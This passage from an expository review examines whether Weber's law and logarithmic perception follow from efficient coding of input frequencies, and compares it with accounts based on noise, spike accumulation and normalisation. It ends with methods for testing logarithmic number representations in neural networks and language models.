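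Adaptation provides a similar test for orientation. Mao and colleagues showed five people a pattern with a single tilt for one minute, and again for five seconds before every trial, and tested how well they could tell two tilts apart. Compared with adaptation to a control pattern that contained all orientations equally, discrimination improved at the adapting tilt, improved mildly at right angles to it, and became slightly worse in between. The total of √J over all orientations hardly changed, as expected if a fixed capacity shifts towards the orientations that have become common.

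Infomax explains the improvement at the adapting tilt, but the smaller one at right angles is harder to predict from a stimulus with only one tilt in it. Mao and colleagues looked for an explanation in natural viewing. In their retinal video, the orientations in upcoming frames clustered around the average orientation of the preceding ones, so recent input is a good guide to what the eye will see next. They describe the match between the video and the changes in precision as qualitative. (An artificial network trained to predict video frames showed the same changes.)

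The predicted change in precision is clearest when only the range of values changes. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, kept every number in the range equally common. In one task, 36 people estimated the number of dots in a half-second display, with ranges of 50 to 70, 40 to 80 or 30 to 90. With a flat distribution, the fixed capacity assumed in the derivation above gives the same prediction under every objective. The same number of distinguishable steps has to cover the whole range, so tripling the range's width should triple the noise.

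People's estimates of the number of dots varied more when the range of possible numbers was wider, but the standard deviation grew less than in proportion to the range's width. For displays of 60 dots, it was 4.2 in the narrow range, 6.8 in the middle one and 8.4 in the wide one. Constant noise in the responses does not explain the shortfall. If such noise were added to proportional growth, the results from the narrow and middle ranges would imply a variance of about 94 in the wide range, but the observed variance was about 71. In a second task, people compared the averages of two series of numerals drawn from 35 to 65 or from 10 to 90. For people to choose the higher series nine times in ten, the averages had to differ by 7 in the narrow range and 12.6 in the wide one.

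Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain both results by assuming that the observer chooses how much capacity to use, instead of having a fixed amount. The observer can collect n internal signals, each of which adds the same precision and uses the same amount of some resource, such as energy. In the estimation task, the expected squared error for a range of width w is proportional to w²/n. Resource use is proportional to n, so the best trade-off has n proportional to w, and the noise grows only as √w. In the comparison task, errors are likely only when the two averages are close, which happens less often in a wide range. The expected loss is therefore proportional to w/n, so the best n is proportional to √w and the noise grows as w^0.75.

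| Task | Range wider by | Growth in internal noise if capacity is fixed | If capacity is costly | At the best-fitting exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating dots | 3 times | 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| Comparing averages | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |

The same theory also fit other researchers' data well. Frydman and Jin had varied the range of amounts of money in choices between a guaranteed amount and a lottery, and the best-fitting exponent was 0.68, close to the predicted 0.75. Precision depends on the distribution, as efficient coding requires, but the premise that the total of √J is fixed fails when the range changes. That premise held in the adaptation experiment, where the set of possible orientations stayed the same and only their frequencies changed.

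People in the dot task also kept some compression that a flat distribution does not justify. A logarithmic encoding function fitted an estimated 88% of them better than a linear one, but only 46% of people in the comparison task. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford suggest that people learn this compression over a lifetime in which small numbers are more common, and that an hour in the laboratory adjusts it without replacing it. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish lifelong learning from an inborn logarithmic scale.

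Precision can also change when stimulus frequencies do not. Schaffner and colleagues asked people which of two patterns was closer to diagonal, always showing near-horizontal and near-vertical patterns most often. Under one rule, every correct answer earned the same reward. Under the other, the reward was larger the closer the chosen pattern was to diagonal, so mistakes between very different tilts lost people more reward. A code that maximises reward should then shift some precision to the rare diagonal patterns. Over training, accuracy rose more for diagonal patterns than for the others under the second rule, and it did not change under the first.

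People were more accurate for common orientations under both rules. Averaged over training, accuracy declined somewhat more steeply towards the diagonals under the second rule, so the case for a reward-maximising code depends on the change during training. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford also cite an experiment with dot arrays in which a similar change in the reward rule had no detectable effect on the encoding. Frequency and reward both seem to affect precision, but the effect of reward is less consistent.

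### How often people need each number

Theorists have tried hardest to derive a logarithmic scale from real input frequencies in the case of number. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked which internal scale would minimise the error in representing numbers if each error counted in proportion to how often people need the number. He estimated that need from natural language, where the frequency of number words falls roughly as 1/n². On this estimate people need 7 about one forty-ninth as often as they need 1. In the best scale, the slope is proportional to the square root of the frequency:

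f′(n) ∝ √p(n) ∝ 1/n

Integrating gives f(n) ∝ log n. In the terms of the previous section, this code has q = 1, so Weber's law holds only if the input-frequency exponent α is 2.

Samuel Cheyette and Piantadosi later derived the pattern of errors without assuming an internal scale. Their observer may respond to n objects with any distribution of answers, and the best distribution minimises the squared error. Before looking, the observer assigns each number a probability p(n) equal to its frequency, and looking can change those probabilities by only a limited number of bits. Identifying n exactly takes log₂(1/p(n)) bits. If p(n) ∝ 1/n², that is 0.7 bits for 1, 3.9 for 3, 4.7 for 4 and 7.4 for 10.

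When people estimated the number of dots in displays of 1 to 15, the model fitted their answers best with an information limit of about 4.2 bits. With that limit, it predicts almost perfect answers up to about four dots, and beyond that, estimates whose spread grows in proportion to the number of dots. Psychologists have often attributed these two patterns to two separate systems, one exact and one approximate. The model also predicts that people will make errors even for small numbers when displays are very brief, because they have less time to gather information, and experiments found such errors.

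These derivations give good reasons for a compressed number scale, but they do not support the claim that number frequencies follow 1/n. They assume that frequencies follow 1/n² and reach Weber's law by minimising error. Under infomax, the same frequencies would make the threshold grow a hundredfold whenever the number grows tenfold. The exponent also depends on what the researcher counts. Numbers in written text, as opposed to number words, gave an α of about 0.77 in the previous section. With that α, q would have to be about 2.6 to produce Weber's law, which is higher than in any of the objectives considered there. Cheyette and Piantadosi found that their model behaves similarly with other exponents, so its success is only weak evidence about which exponent is right.

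Estimates of number follow Weber's law less regularly than it once seemed. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, re-examined two datasets often cited as typical examples and concluded that the growth of errors with number depends on the task and the stimuli. In Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's dot task, the spread of estimates was largest near the middle of each range and shrank towards the top, partly because people could not answer outside the range. Explanations of Weber's law for number also need not start from frequency of use. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, derive the law from a limit on how much information vision can carry about the locations of objects.

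### Whether the theory assumes what it should explain

Under infomax the threshold is proportional to 1/p(s), so anyone can get a perfect fit by taking the reciprocal of a measured threshold curve and calling it the input distribution. Such a fit is circular, so testing the theory requires independent knowledge of the input distribution. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, considered quantitative knowledge of natural signals essential to the theory's success. He called the approach ecological because it tries to predict neural processing from the physical properties of an animal's surroundings.

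A related difficulty is that frequency depends on the scale of measurement. If brightness follows a 1/s distribution, its logarithm follows a flat one, so dim values are especially common on the first scale but not on the second. This doesn't affect infomax, which puts equally many inputs in each internal level whatever the units. It does affect other objectives, such as minimising squared error, which made the threshold grow only 2.2 times per decade with a 1/s distribution. If errors are measured in logarithmic units instead, the input distribution becomes flat, each decade gets a third of the levels, and the same objective produces Weber's law. But choosing logarithmic units already assumes that ratios are what matter.

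The evidence for frequency matching answers these objections well. Laughlin measured contrasts separately from the fly's responses, Manning and colleagues used disparities recorded for another purpose, and researchers chose the frequencies in the number experiments. In all three cases, precision changed in the predicted direction, though often by less than infomax with a fixed capacity requires. But none of these distributions was a 1/s distribution of magnitudes.

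Weight is a better test of that claim because Weber began with it and researchers have measured everyday objects. *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* (Bays, 2024) reports that the masses and volumes of objects people can lift are approximately log-normal, with a correlation of 0.67. A log-normal distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic axis, unlike a 1/s distribution, which is flat.

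Bays used these statistics to explain the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. The larger object is light for its size, meaning that objects of that size are usually heavier. As in Wei and Stocker's theory, estimates shift away from common values, so the larger object feels lighter than it is. In data from 30 people who lifted pairs of cubes, the smaller cube felt heavier on average in every pair, and the model reproduced how the illusion varied with mass and volume.

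Bays fitted the distribution's position, slope and width, along with two scaling constants, to each person's judgements rather than using the measured distribution directly. The typical fitted width, as a standard deviation of log mass at a given volume, was 3.22, against 0.361 in the sample of real objects. With the measured width, infomax predicts a Weber fraction about seven times higher for an object two standard deviations from the typical weight for its size than for a typical object. The fitted distribution is so wide that it is nearly flat over that range and predicts only a slight rise. The distribution fitted to people's judgements is therefore closer to 1/s than the distribution of the sampled objects. The sample may partly explain this difference, since a list of objects does not record how often people lift each one.

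Even if the measured distribution is right, infomax does not rule out Weber's law for weight altogether. For a log-normal distribution, the local input-frequency exponent is

α(s) = 1 + (log s − μ)/σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log s, using natural logarithms. At the typical weight α is exactly 1 and Weber's law holds. For lighter objects α is smaller, so thresholds should grow more slowly than weight, and for heavier objects they should grow faster. A test would have to cover a range of weights wide enough to show this bend, and use a distribution that records how often people lift each weight.

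## Explanations of Weber's law that do not rest on input frequency

Weber's law does not by itself show that an observer has adapted to the frequencies of its inputs. The infomax derivation assumed constant noise. If the size of the noise, σ(s), varies with the stimulus and f(s) is the average internal response, the threshold is proportional to σ(s)/f′(s). Two very different systems then have the same thresholds:

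logarithmic scale, constant noise: f(s) = log s, σ(s) = k, threshold = k / (1/s) = ks

linear scale, growing noise: f(s) = s, σ(s) = ks, threshold = ks / 1 = ks

The logarithmic system spaces large magnitudes closer together. The linear system spaces all magnitudes evenly, but its responses to large ones are noisier. Any smoothly rising curve f(s) gives Weber's law if its noise is k·s·f′(s). If noise grows with magnitude for physical reasons, a linear scale can produce Weber's law regardless of input frequencies.

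### Separating the scale from the noise

Thresholds cannot separate the two systems, but a second kind of measurement might. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, combine thresholds with magnitude ratings of the kind Stevens collected. They assume that a person's average rating tracks f(s), while the threshold reflects f(s) and the noise together. If ratings follow a power law, f(s) = s^β, and thresholds follow Weber's law, then

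σ(s) ∝ s·f′(s) ∝ s^β = f(s)

Weber's law and Stevens's power law can both hold, whatever the power law's exponent, but the noise must then grow in proportion to the average response. The spread of people's ratings should also grow in proportion to the average rating, and Green and Luce found roughly this for the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone.

Both laws fail for faint stimuli, so Zhou and colleagues also tried a more flexible noise model, based on recordings from neurons. At low firing rates, the variance σ² of a neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean f, as in a Poisson process, where spikes occur independently at some average rate. At higher rates, the variance grows more like the square of the mean. The formula σ² = f + g²f² covers both cases, and g sets where the transition between them occurs. Zhou and colleagues took existing thresholds and ratings for sweetness, saltiness,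 visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound, fitted a curve to the thresholds, and used the formula to calculate the ratings from that curve.

The calculated ratings matched the measured ones well for all five attributes, but Zhou and colleagues had adjusted three parameters to fit the measured ratings. Constant noise, which the logarithmic account assumes, did worse than the flexible formula but generally better than purely Poisson or purely proportional noise. The results favour noise that grows with the response, but not by enough to rule out constant noise for every sense.

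With constant noise, no single input distribution could explain both Zeng's thresholds for a pure tone and Stevens's loudness ratings. Both can hold if the noise grows as s^0.21, which is loudness to the power 0.7. The exponent of 0.7 lies between those for Poisson noise (0.5) and proportional noise (1).

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that, unlike ratings of a single stimulus, comparisons of two clearly distinct stimuli seem to follow the number of just-noticeable steps between them. Under Weber's law, that number is logarithmic for every combination of scale and noise, so if they are right, comparisons that look logarithmic are not evidence of a logarithmic code.

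### Minimising relative error

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for Bayesian optimality of psychophysical laws*, keep the idea of limited capacity but change what the code optimises. Their observer minimises relative error, so that an error of 1 in judging 10 is as bad as an error of 10 in judging 100. Varshney and Sun (2013), in *Why do we perceive logarithmically?*, describe the internal scale as a fixed number of evenly spaced levels, each standing for a range of stimuli. Near s, that range has a width proportional to 1/f′(s), so the average squared relative error is proportional to

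∫ p(s) / (s·f′(s))² ds

With f limited to the range from 0 to 1, the best code has f′(s) ∝ (p(s)/s²)^(1/3). If p(s) ∝ s^−α, the threshold grows as s^((2 + α)/3).

Weber's law again holds exactly at α = 1, but input frequencies have much less influence than under infomax. When the stimulus is ten times larger, the threshold is 4.6 times larger at α = 0 and about 22 times larger at α = 2. Under infomax, it would be unchanged at α = 0 and 100 times larger at α = 2. This weaker influence of input frequencies explains why Varshney and Sun can call a logarithmic scale nearly optimal for any power-law distribution.

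A second version of the model assumes that the brain stores its levels in compressed form, with short codes for common levels and long codes for rare ones. The limit then applies to the average code length instead of the number of levels. Finer levels near s reduce the average error and lengthen the average code, both in proportion to p(s), so p(s) cancels and f′(s) ∝ 1/s for every input distribution. Varshney and Sun find this plausible for numbers, which people often store for later use, but less plausible for urgent sensory signals, because compression takes time.

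They tested the uncompressed version on recordings of rainforest mammals and of a man reading English sentences. After removing the silences, they measured how often each sound intensity occurred and calculated the best scale for relative error. For both recordings, this scale was nearly logarithmic in intensity. This is a weak test, since the theory gives a nearly logarithmic scale for most broad distributions.

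Choosing relative error nearly assumes the result, as does measuring errors in logarithmic units. Varshney and Sun justify the choice by pointing out that people notice relative changes, which is Weber's law itself. An independent reason would have to come from the consequences of errors. They give an example in which confusing three lions with five may matter more than confusing 98 deer with 100. But whether an animal's losses generally depend on ratios is an empirical question, and they do not measure this.

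### Coding for an unknown environment

A code that closely fits one environment may serve an animal badly in another. Howard and Shankar (2016), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, therefore ask how to place a limited number of receptors along a scale when the statistics of the world are unknown. Their theory covers quantities, such as position on the retina, that the brain represents by which receptors respond, but not weight or brightness, which a single receptor can represent by how strongly it responds.

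Howard and Shankar first require each receptor to share as much information with the next receptor as with the previous one. Two neighbouring receptors are redundant if the signal hardly changes between them, so the right spacing depends on the distance over which the signal changes. If nothing is known about that distance, the only available unit is the spacing already used. They compare this to guessing how long a building will last when only its age is known, in which case one that has stood for 100 years has an even chance of standing for another 100. Each gap between receptors must therefore be a fixed multiple, 1 + c, of the gap before it.

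Even spacing, with c = 0, also meets this requirement. Howard and Shankar rule it out by requiring the receptors to carry equal information about signals that vary over short and long distances. With even spacing, information falls in proportion as the signal becomes smoother, whereas growing gaps keep it nearly constant except for signals that vary over very short distances. Adding an evenly spaced patch of 1/c receptors at the start of the scale corrects this exception. If c = 0.1, the patch has ten receptors, and the array captures 11 independent values of any signal within its range, however smooth. Beyond the patch, the gap at position x is proportional to x, as Weber's law requires.

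The eye has this layout. In the visual cortex of macaques, each neuron responds to a region of the visual field whose width is nearly constant in the fovea, the central area of sharpest vision, and grows linearly with distance from the centre outside it. The theory accounts for both areas, whereas a simple appeal to Weber's law would explain only the outer, logarithmic one. Howard and Shankar expected similar scaling for time and number, where they considered the neural evidence less precise. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* has since reported this scaling for time. It also describes a practical advantage of logarithmic spacing. An artificial network built with such time cells learned digits spoken at normal speed and then recognised much faster and slower speech without retraining.

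Ignorance is still an assumption about p(s). Howard and Shankar acknowledge that if some distances of variation were known to be more likely than others, maximising information would not lead to logarithmic spacing far from the centre. A 1/s distribution makes every tenfold range equally common, so it naturally describes not knowing the scale of the next input. A 1/s code might therefore reflect either long experience of 1/s inputs, as in infomax, or a lack of reliable experience.

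### Fluctuations in natural light and sound

Noise can also come from outside the observer. Pednekar, Krishnadas and colleagues (2023), in *Weber’s Law of perception is a consequence of resolving the intensity*, measured how much natural signals fluctuate when the source stays the same. They rustled the leaves of neighbouring branches 154 times, recorded the sound, and compared its intensity at each moment across the repetitions. The standard deviation grew in proportion to the mean, with a slope of 0.98, and was constant after a logarithmic transformation. Other natural sounds and daylight images gave similar results.

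These fluctuations limit how well any observer can estimate the average intensity s. The mean squared error of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than 1/J(s), where J(s) is the Fisher information. This limit is called the Cramér–Rao bound. If the signal's standard deviation is proportional to s, the smallest typical error is too, so even a noiseless sensor would follow Weber's law, regardless of how common each intensity is. Pednekar and colleagues found that human thresholds for light and sound come close to this bound, and concluded that Weber's law can be explained without internal noise or the statistics of the information carried by the signals.

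The claim about internal noise is too strong. The human thresholds were measured in the laboratory with artificial light and sound, so the fluctuations of leaves and sunlight did not limit them. The measurements make more sense if nervous systems have evolved or learned not to be much more precise than natural signals allow, in which case something inside the observer still limits precision in the laboratory. The account also explains little about length and number, since the length of a drawn line does not fluctuate.

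### Accumulating noisy spikes

An experiment on rats provides the most direct evidence for an internal limit. In *The mechanistic foundation of Weber's law*, Pardo-Vazquez, Castiñeiras-de Saa and colleagues played bursts of noise to five rats through headphones, and the rats had to indicate which ear received the louder sound. The average level was 20, 40 or 60 decibels. A given difference in decibels is a fixed ratio of sound pressures, so Weber's law predicts equal accuracy at all three levels. For the group as a whole, accuracy did not differ significantly between them. Accuracy was also the same when identical bursts of noise were repeated across trials, so variation in the sound did not limit it.

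The rats did, however, take longer to decide when both sounds were quieter, and the whole distribution of reaction times stretched by a common factor. The distribution at one level, once stretched, explained more than 99% of the variance in the shape of the distribution at another. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues found the same pattern in people judging sounds and in rats judging mixtures of smells, in the conditions where Weber's law held.

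They then asked which decision processes could produce such exact stretching. They considered a broad class of models in which evidence changes over time until it reaches a bound and triggers a choice. Apart from one solution they judged biologically implausible, they found that four conditions must hold: the variance of the evidence is proportional to its mean, firing rates are a power function of intensity, the bound stays constant, and the animal accumulates evidence without forgetting any.

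A simple counter illustrates why these conditions give Weber's law. It adds one for each spike from the left ear, subtracts one for each spike from the right, and makes a choice when the total reaches +θ or −θ. If both sounds become louder by the same factor, both firing rates also grow by a common factor. Poisson spikes at higher rates have the same statistics as the original spikes played back faster, so each side is as likely to win as before, but the decision comes sooner. If s₁ is the stronger stimulus and firing rates are proportional to s^β, then

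probability correct = 1 / (1 + (s₂/s₁)^(βθ))

Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the stimuli. With the fitted values, β = 0.089 and θ of about 48 spikes, the formula gives 75% correct answers for a difference of 2.2 decibels, which was the rats' threshold. Firing rates at 60 decibels would be about 1.5 times those at 20 decibels, so decisions would take about two-thirds as long.

The model predicts that Weber's law should fail if a sound stops before the count reaches the bound, because the louder pair will have produced more spikes and so more evidence. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues shortened the sounds, and accuracy fell faster at 20 decibels than at 40, as predicted. A theory in which Weber's law is a property of the sensory code alone does not explain this dependence on time. The reaction times are also evidence against a logarithmic code with constant noise. Under such a code, raising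 both levels equally would not change the difference between the responses, so decisions would be no faster.

With an exponent as small as 0.089, however, the encoding function is almost logarithmic. The experiment rules out a logarithm with constant noise more clearly than it rules out strong compression. It also doesn't explain why the exponent is so small, and input frequencies might be part of the reason.

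### Competition and normalisation

*Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* also attributes Weber's law to the process of choosing, but through competition between neurons. The theory assumes that neurons encode each stimulus linearly. Two pools of neurons, one for each option, excite themselves, and both receive inhibition that grows with the activity of the whole network. Stronger stimuli produce more inhibition as well as more excitation, so the chance that one pool wins depends mainly on the ratio of the inputs.

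The article tests this in a simulated network of 1,000 simple neurons. Weber's law held approximately near the threshold, but the ratio needed for easy, highly accurate choices was not constant. The Weber fraction followed a slight curve as the stimulus grew, as it does in many experiments, but the model could not reproduce the large rise seen for very dim lights. The model's reaction times stretched only approximately, while the rats' stretched almost perfectly, so the spike-counting model has better support for that task. The simulated inputs also had Poisson noise, which makes it harder to tell how much inhibition alone contributes.

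Divisive normalisation is a related and more widespread mechanism. Each neuron's response is its own input divided by the pooled input of a group of neurons. In a version with equal weights,

response of neuron i = r·xᵢⁿ / (bⁿ + x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + …)

where r is the maximum response, b sets the input level at which responses begin to saturate, and n sets how sharply they rise. If the inputs are large compared with b, doubling all of them leaves every response almost unchanged. The neurons then represent ratios, much as Laughlin's fly cells responded to contrast instead of brightness.

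Researchers often describe normalisation as efficient coding, and Bucher and Brandenburger (2022), in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, prove when this is correct. When noise is low and all responses use the same amount of energy, normalisation carries the most information possible within its response range if and only if the inputs follow a particular multivariate Pareto distribution, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. The exponent n must match the shape of the distribution, and each input's weight in the pool must match its typical size.

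The case of a single input shows why. The cumulative distribution is then

F(x) = xⁿ / (bⁿ + xⁿ)

which is the normalisation formula itself, apart from the maximum response. This is the infomax rule again, with each stimulus encoded by its percentile. The local input-frequency exponent of this distribution is 1 at x = b, lower for smaller inputs and higher for larger ones. With constant noise and n = 1, the Weber fraction is therefore lowest at b and about three times as high at one-tenth of b or ten times b. A single normalising neuron follows Weber's law only over a limited range, unless the pool or b shifts with the surroundings.

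Bucher and Brandenburger compared the distribution with the responses of pairs of image filters to natural photographs. The distribution fitted better than a standard alternative with the same number of parameters, and the fitted shape parameter averaged 1.2, comparable to exponents measured in neurons. They do not regard this as conclusive, because a different metabolic cost would also change the required distribution. A mismatch could therefore mean either that the code is inefficient or that the assumed cost is wrong.

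Their proof shows that a mechanistic explanation and an efficiency explanation can both be correct. Normalisation describes how neurons produce a response, and efficient coding can explain why its parameters have the values they do. Efficient coding could also explain the exponent β in spike counting, if evolution or learning had adjusted it to the inputs. An efficiency explanation is wrong only if the parameters would have been the same with different input frequencies.

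### If only the input frequencies changed

Suppose an animal moves from an environment where p(s) is proportional to 1/s to one where all values of s are equally common, while physical noise, signal fluctuations and costs stay the same. The table shows how much the threshold increases when the stimulus is ten times larger, after the animal has had time to adapt.

| Account | Inputs proportional to 1/s | All values equally common |
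|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 10 times | No increase |
| Relative error, fixed number of levels | 10 times | 4.6 times |
| Relative error, compressed storage | 10 times | 10 times |
| Unknown environment (Howard and Shankar) | 10 times | 10 times |
| Natural fluctuations (Pednekar and colleagues) | 10 times | 10 times |
| Spike accumulation (Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues) | 10 times | 10 times |
| Global inhibition | About 10 times | About 10 times |
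| Divisive normalisation | About 10 times near b | The same if its parameters are fixed; smaller if they adapt |

In the number experiments in the previous section, the noise shifted within an hour towards whichever numbers had become rare. This is hard to explain with any account that predicts no change, and it fits infomax and the first relative-error model better. The relative-error model could also explain, without appealing to lifelong habits, why many people kept a compressed scale when all numbers of dots were equally common, because relative error favours some compression even for a flat distribution.

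For loudness, there is weak evidence against an explanation based on input frequency. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues gave rats blocks with only hard or only easy comparisons, and accuracy for a given difference did not change. The evidence is weak because the blocks changed how often each difference between the ears occurred, while efficient coding of loudness depends on how often each level occurs.

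An improvement for common stimuli would not settle the matter either, because an animal could achieve it by waiting for more evidence before it decides. Reaction times can help distinguish this strategy from a more precise code, since a higher bound makes decisions slower as well as more accurate, whereas a more precise code can improve accuracy without delay.

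## What it means for a network's representation to be logarithmic

Researchers who study animals measure discrimination thresholds and infer the internal scale from them. Those who study artificial networks can read every internal value directly, but "logarithmic" can then refer to four different measurements, which often give conflicting results.

Suppose a layer has N units and the input has a magnitude s. Each value of s produces a vector of N activations, and as s grows the vector traces a curve through N-dimensional space. A researcher can measure how fast the vector moves along the curve, how far apart two distant points on it are, how well a simple formula recovers s from the vector, or how the network answers questions about s.

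| Measurement | Logarithmic result | Does efficient coding predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a small change in s | Falls as 1/s² | Yes, under infomax with inputs proportional to 1/s and equal noise in every unit |
| Distance between far-apart values | Depends on their ratio | Only if the curve is nearly straight |
| Value recovered by a linear probe | log s is easier to recover than s | No |
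| Answers to comparison questions | Accuracy depends on the ratio | Only if the answers depend on this layer and its noise limits them |

### Sensitivity in a network without noise

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (2022), Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues define the sensitivity of a layer as the sum over its units of the squared derivative of each activation:

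S(s) = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂s)²

Here yᵢ is the activation of unit i, and the square root of S(s) is the speed at which the activation vector moves as s grows. If s can only be a whole number, the squared distance between the vectors for s and s + 1 can replace S(s). On a logarithmic scale the speed is proportional to 1/s, so the sensitivity S(s) falls a hundredfold when s grows tenfold.

This formula closely resembles the Fisher information J(s), which determines thresholds in efficient coding. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that the two are equal if every unit has independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. But the image networks that Benjamin and colleagues studied have no noise at test time, and neither do a language model's activations for a fixed text. The same input always produces the same activations, so any difference between two vectors,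 apart from rounding errors, is enough to tell them apart. Such a network has no discrimination threshold of its own, and a researcher can derive one from its sensitivity only by assuming some noise.

The result depends on which noise the researcher assumes. In a simple network, one can multiply a unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The output stays the same, but that unit now contributes a hundred times as much to the sensitivity. Two networks that compute the same thing would therefore have different thresholds if the researcher assumed equal noise in every unit.

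Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tried to approximate the noise in language models by placing the same number in five different sentences and measuring how much its vector varied. In one model, this spread shrank slightly as the number s grew, roughly as s^−0.19 along the direction that encodes magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, noise of this kind would make thresholds grow as s^0.81, slightly more slowly than Weber's law predicts. But the spread is only a rough substitute for noise, because it reflects real differences between the sentences, which later layers may use or correct for.

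With equal noise, infomax predicts that sensitivity S(s) is proportional to p(s)². The frequency of numbers in written text falls with an exponent of about 0.77, so sensitivity should fall about 35-fold for every tenfold increase in s, rather than a hundredfold.

This prediction covers only neighbouring values. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with a simulated code of two neurons and 30 evenly spaced stimuli. They arrange the responses along a straight line, then bend the line, then fold it back on itself. The steps between neighbours keep the same length, so the Fisher information is identical in all three cases. But in the folded version, responses to stimuli on opposite sides of the fold lie close together, so noise can make those stimuli harder to tell apart and the code carries less information. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026)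 addresses this problem with a measure of distance that covers both fine and coarse distinctions.

Full infomax penalises such confusions, but the derivation of the logarithmic scale leaves them out because its approximation uses only J(s). Kriegeskorte and Wei expect the best code for a single variable in many neurons to be a curve that winds through the available space, balancing its length against how close it comes to itself. The distance between two values' representations would then level off as the values move further apart, so a network could be optimal under infomax and still not have logarithmic distances across the whole range.

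### Comparing tables of distances

Most claims that a network is logarithmic are based on distances between its representations, and the usual method is representational similarity analysis. Suppose a researcher gives a language model several sentences containing each of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. The researcher averages the vectors for each number across its sentences, so that the wording matters less, and measures the distance between every pair of averages.

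Next, we calculate the distances that each theory predicts. The distance between two numbers is proportional to their difference on a linear scale and to the logarithm of their ratio on a logarithmic scale. The table gives that logarithm in doublings. The measured distances here are invented.

| Pair | Linear prediction | Logarithmic prediction | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
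| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 and 8 | 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 8 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |

Finally, the researcher correlates the measured distances with each set of predictions. Researchers often use a rank correlation because it depends only on the order of the distances, not their units. In this example, the rank correlation is 0.93 for the logarithmic predictions and 0.49 for the linear ones.

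Each number appears in three of the six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The 325 pairs formed from the 26 numbers in Cacioli's first study have the same problem. Cacioli therefore tested significance by shuffling the numbers' labels 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time. This shows whether the agreement is better than chance, but not whether the compression is logarithmic, because, as Cacioli acknowledges, any smooth compression of large numbers would produce similar correlations.

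### How curvature misleads

A network could place the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees. The straight-line distances from the first point to the others would be 1, 1.73 and 2. A logarithmic scale, again measured in doublings, would give 1, 1.58 and 2, so the network looks nearly logarithmic when judged by these distances.

But neighbouring points are all exactly 1 apart, so the network represents all four values with the same resolution. On a logarithmic scale, the steps would shrink from 1 to 0.58 and then to 0.42. The distances from the first point level off only because the curve bends back.

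In this case, a rank correlation over all six pairs gives the right answer. On a half-circle, larger differences in value always produce longer straight-line distances, so the correlation is 1 for the linear predictions and 0.86 for the logarithmic ones. The rank correlation may give the wrong answer if the curve bends more sharply at large values. Even when values are evenly spaced along such a curve, the straight-line distance between 3 and 5 can be shorter than that between 1 and 3, as it would be under compression.

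Comparing neighbouring steps separates compression from curvature, as long as the neighbours are close enough. The curve can bend between 4 and 8, so a researcher should also measure 5, 6 and 7. To measure longer distances, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the steps along the shortest route. When they applied this method to the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, a small language model, the years formed a winding curve but were in almost exactly the right order along it, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distance along a curve also seems to matter for what models do. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that the distances along the curve between weekdays or months correlate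 strongly with how much a language model's outputs differ.

The same half-circle can also look linear when tested with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict s as closely as possible. The probe's success is usually given as R², the share of the variation in s that it explains, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A probe that projects the four points onto the half-circle's diameter reaches an R² of 0.98, even though the points lie on a curve.

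A probe can also recover s exactly from a scale that is only approximately logarithmic. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations ln s and s/1,000. Its sensitivity is 1/s² plus one millionth, which is within 1% of the logarithmic case up to s = 100. If there is no noise, a probe can recover s exactly by reading only the second unit, however small that unit's activation is.

None of these measurements determines how the network will answer a question. The readout, the later processing that produces the answer, may stretch the scale again or use different information. Both main models in Cacioli's first study had logarithmic distances between numbers, but the ratio of two numbers predicted accuracy better than their difference in only one of the models.

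### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how these measurements can diverge in practice. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text with a fixed maximum width. The model has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit. It receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain, so it has to work out the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

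A linear probe on the activations after an early layer recovered the number of characters since the last break with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between the averages, and within them the counts formed a twisting curve rather than the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest.

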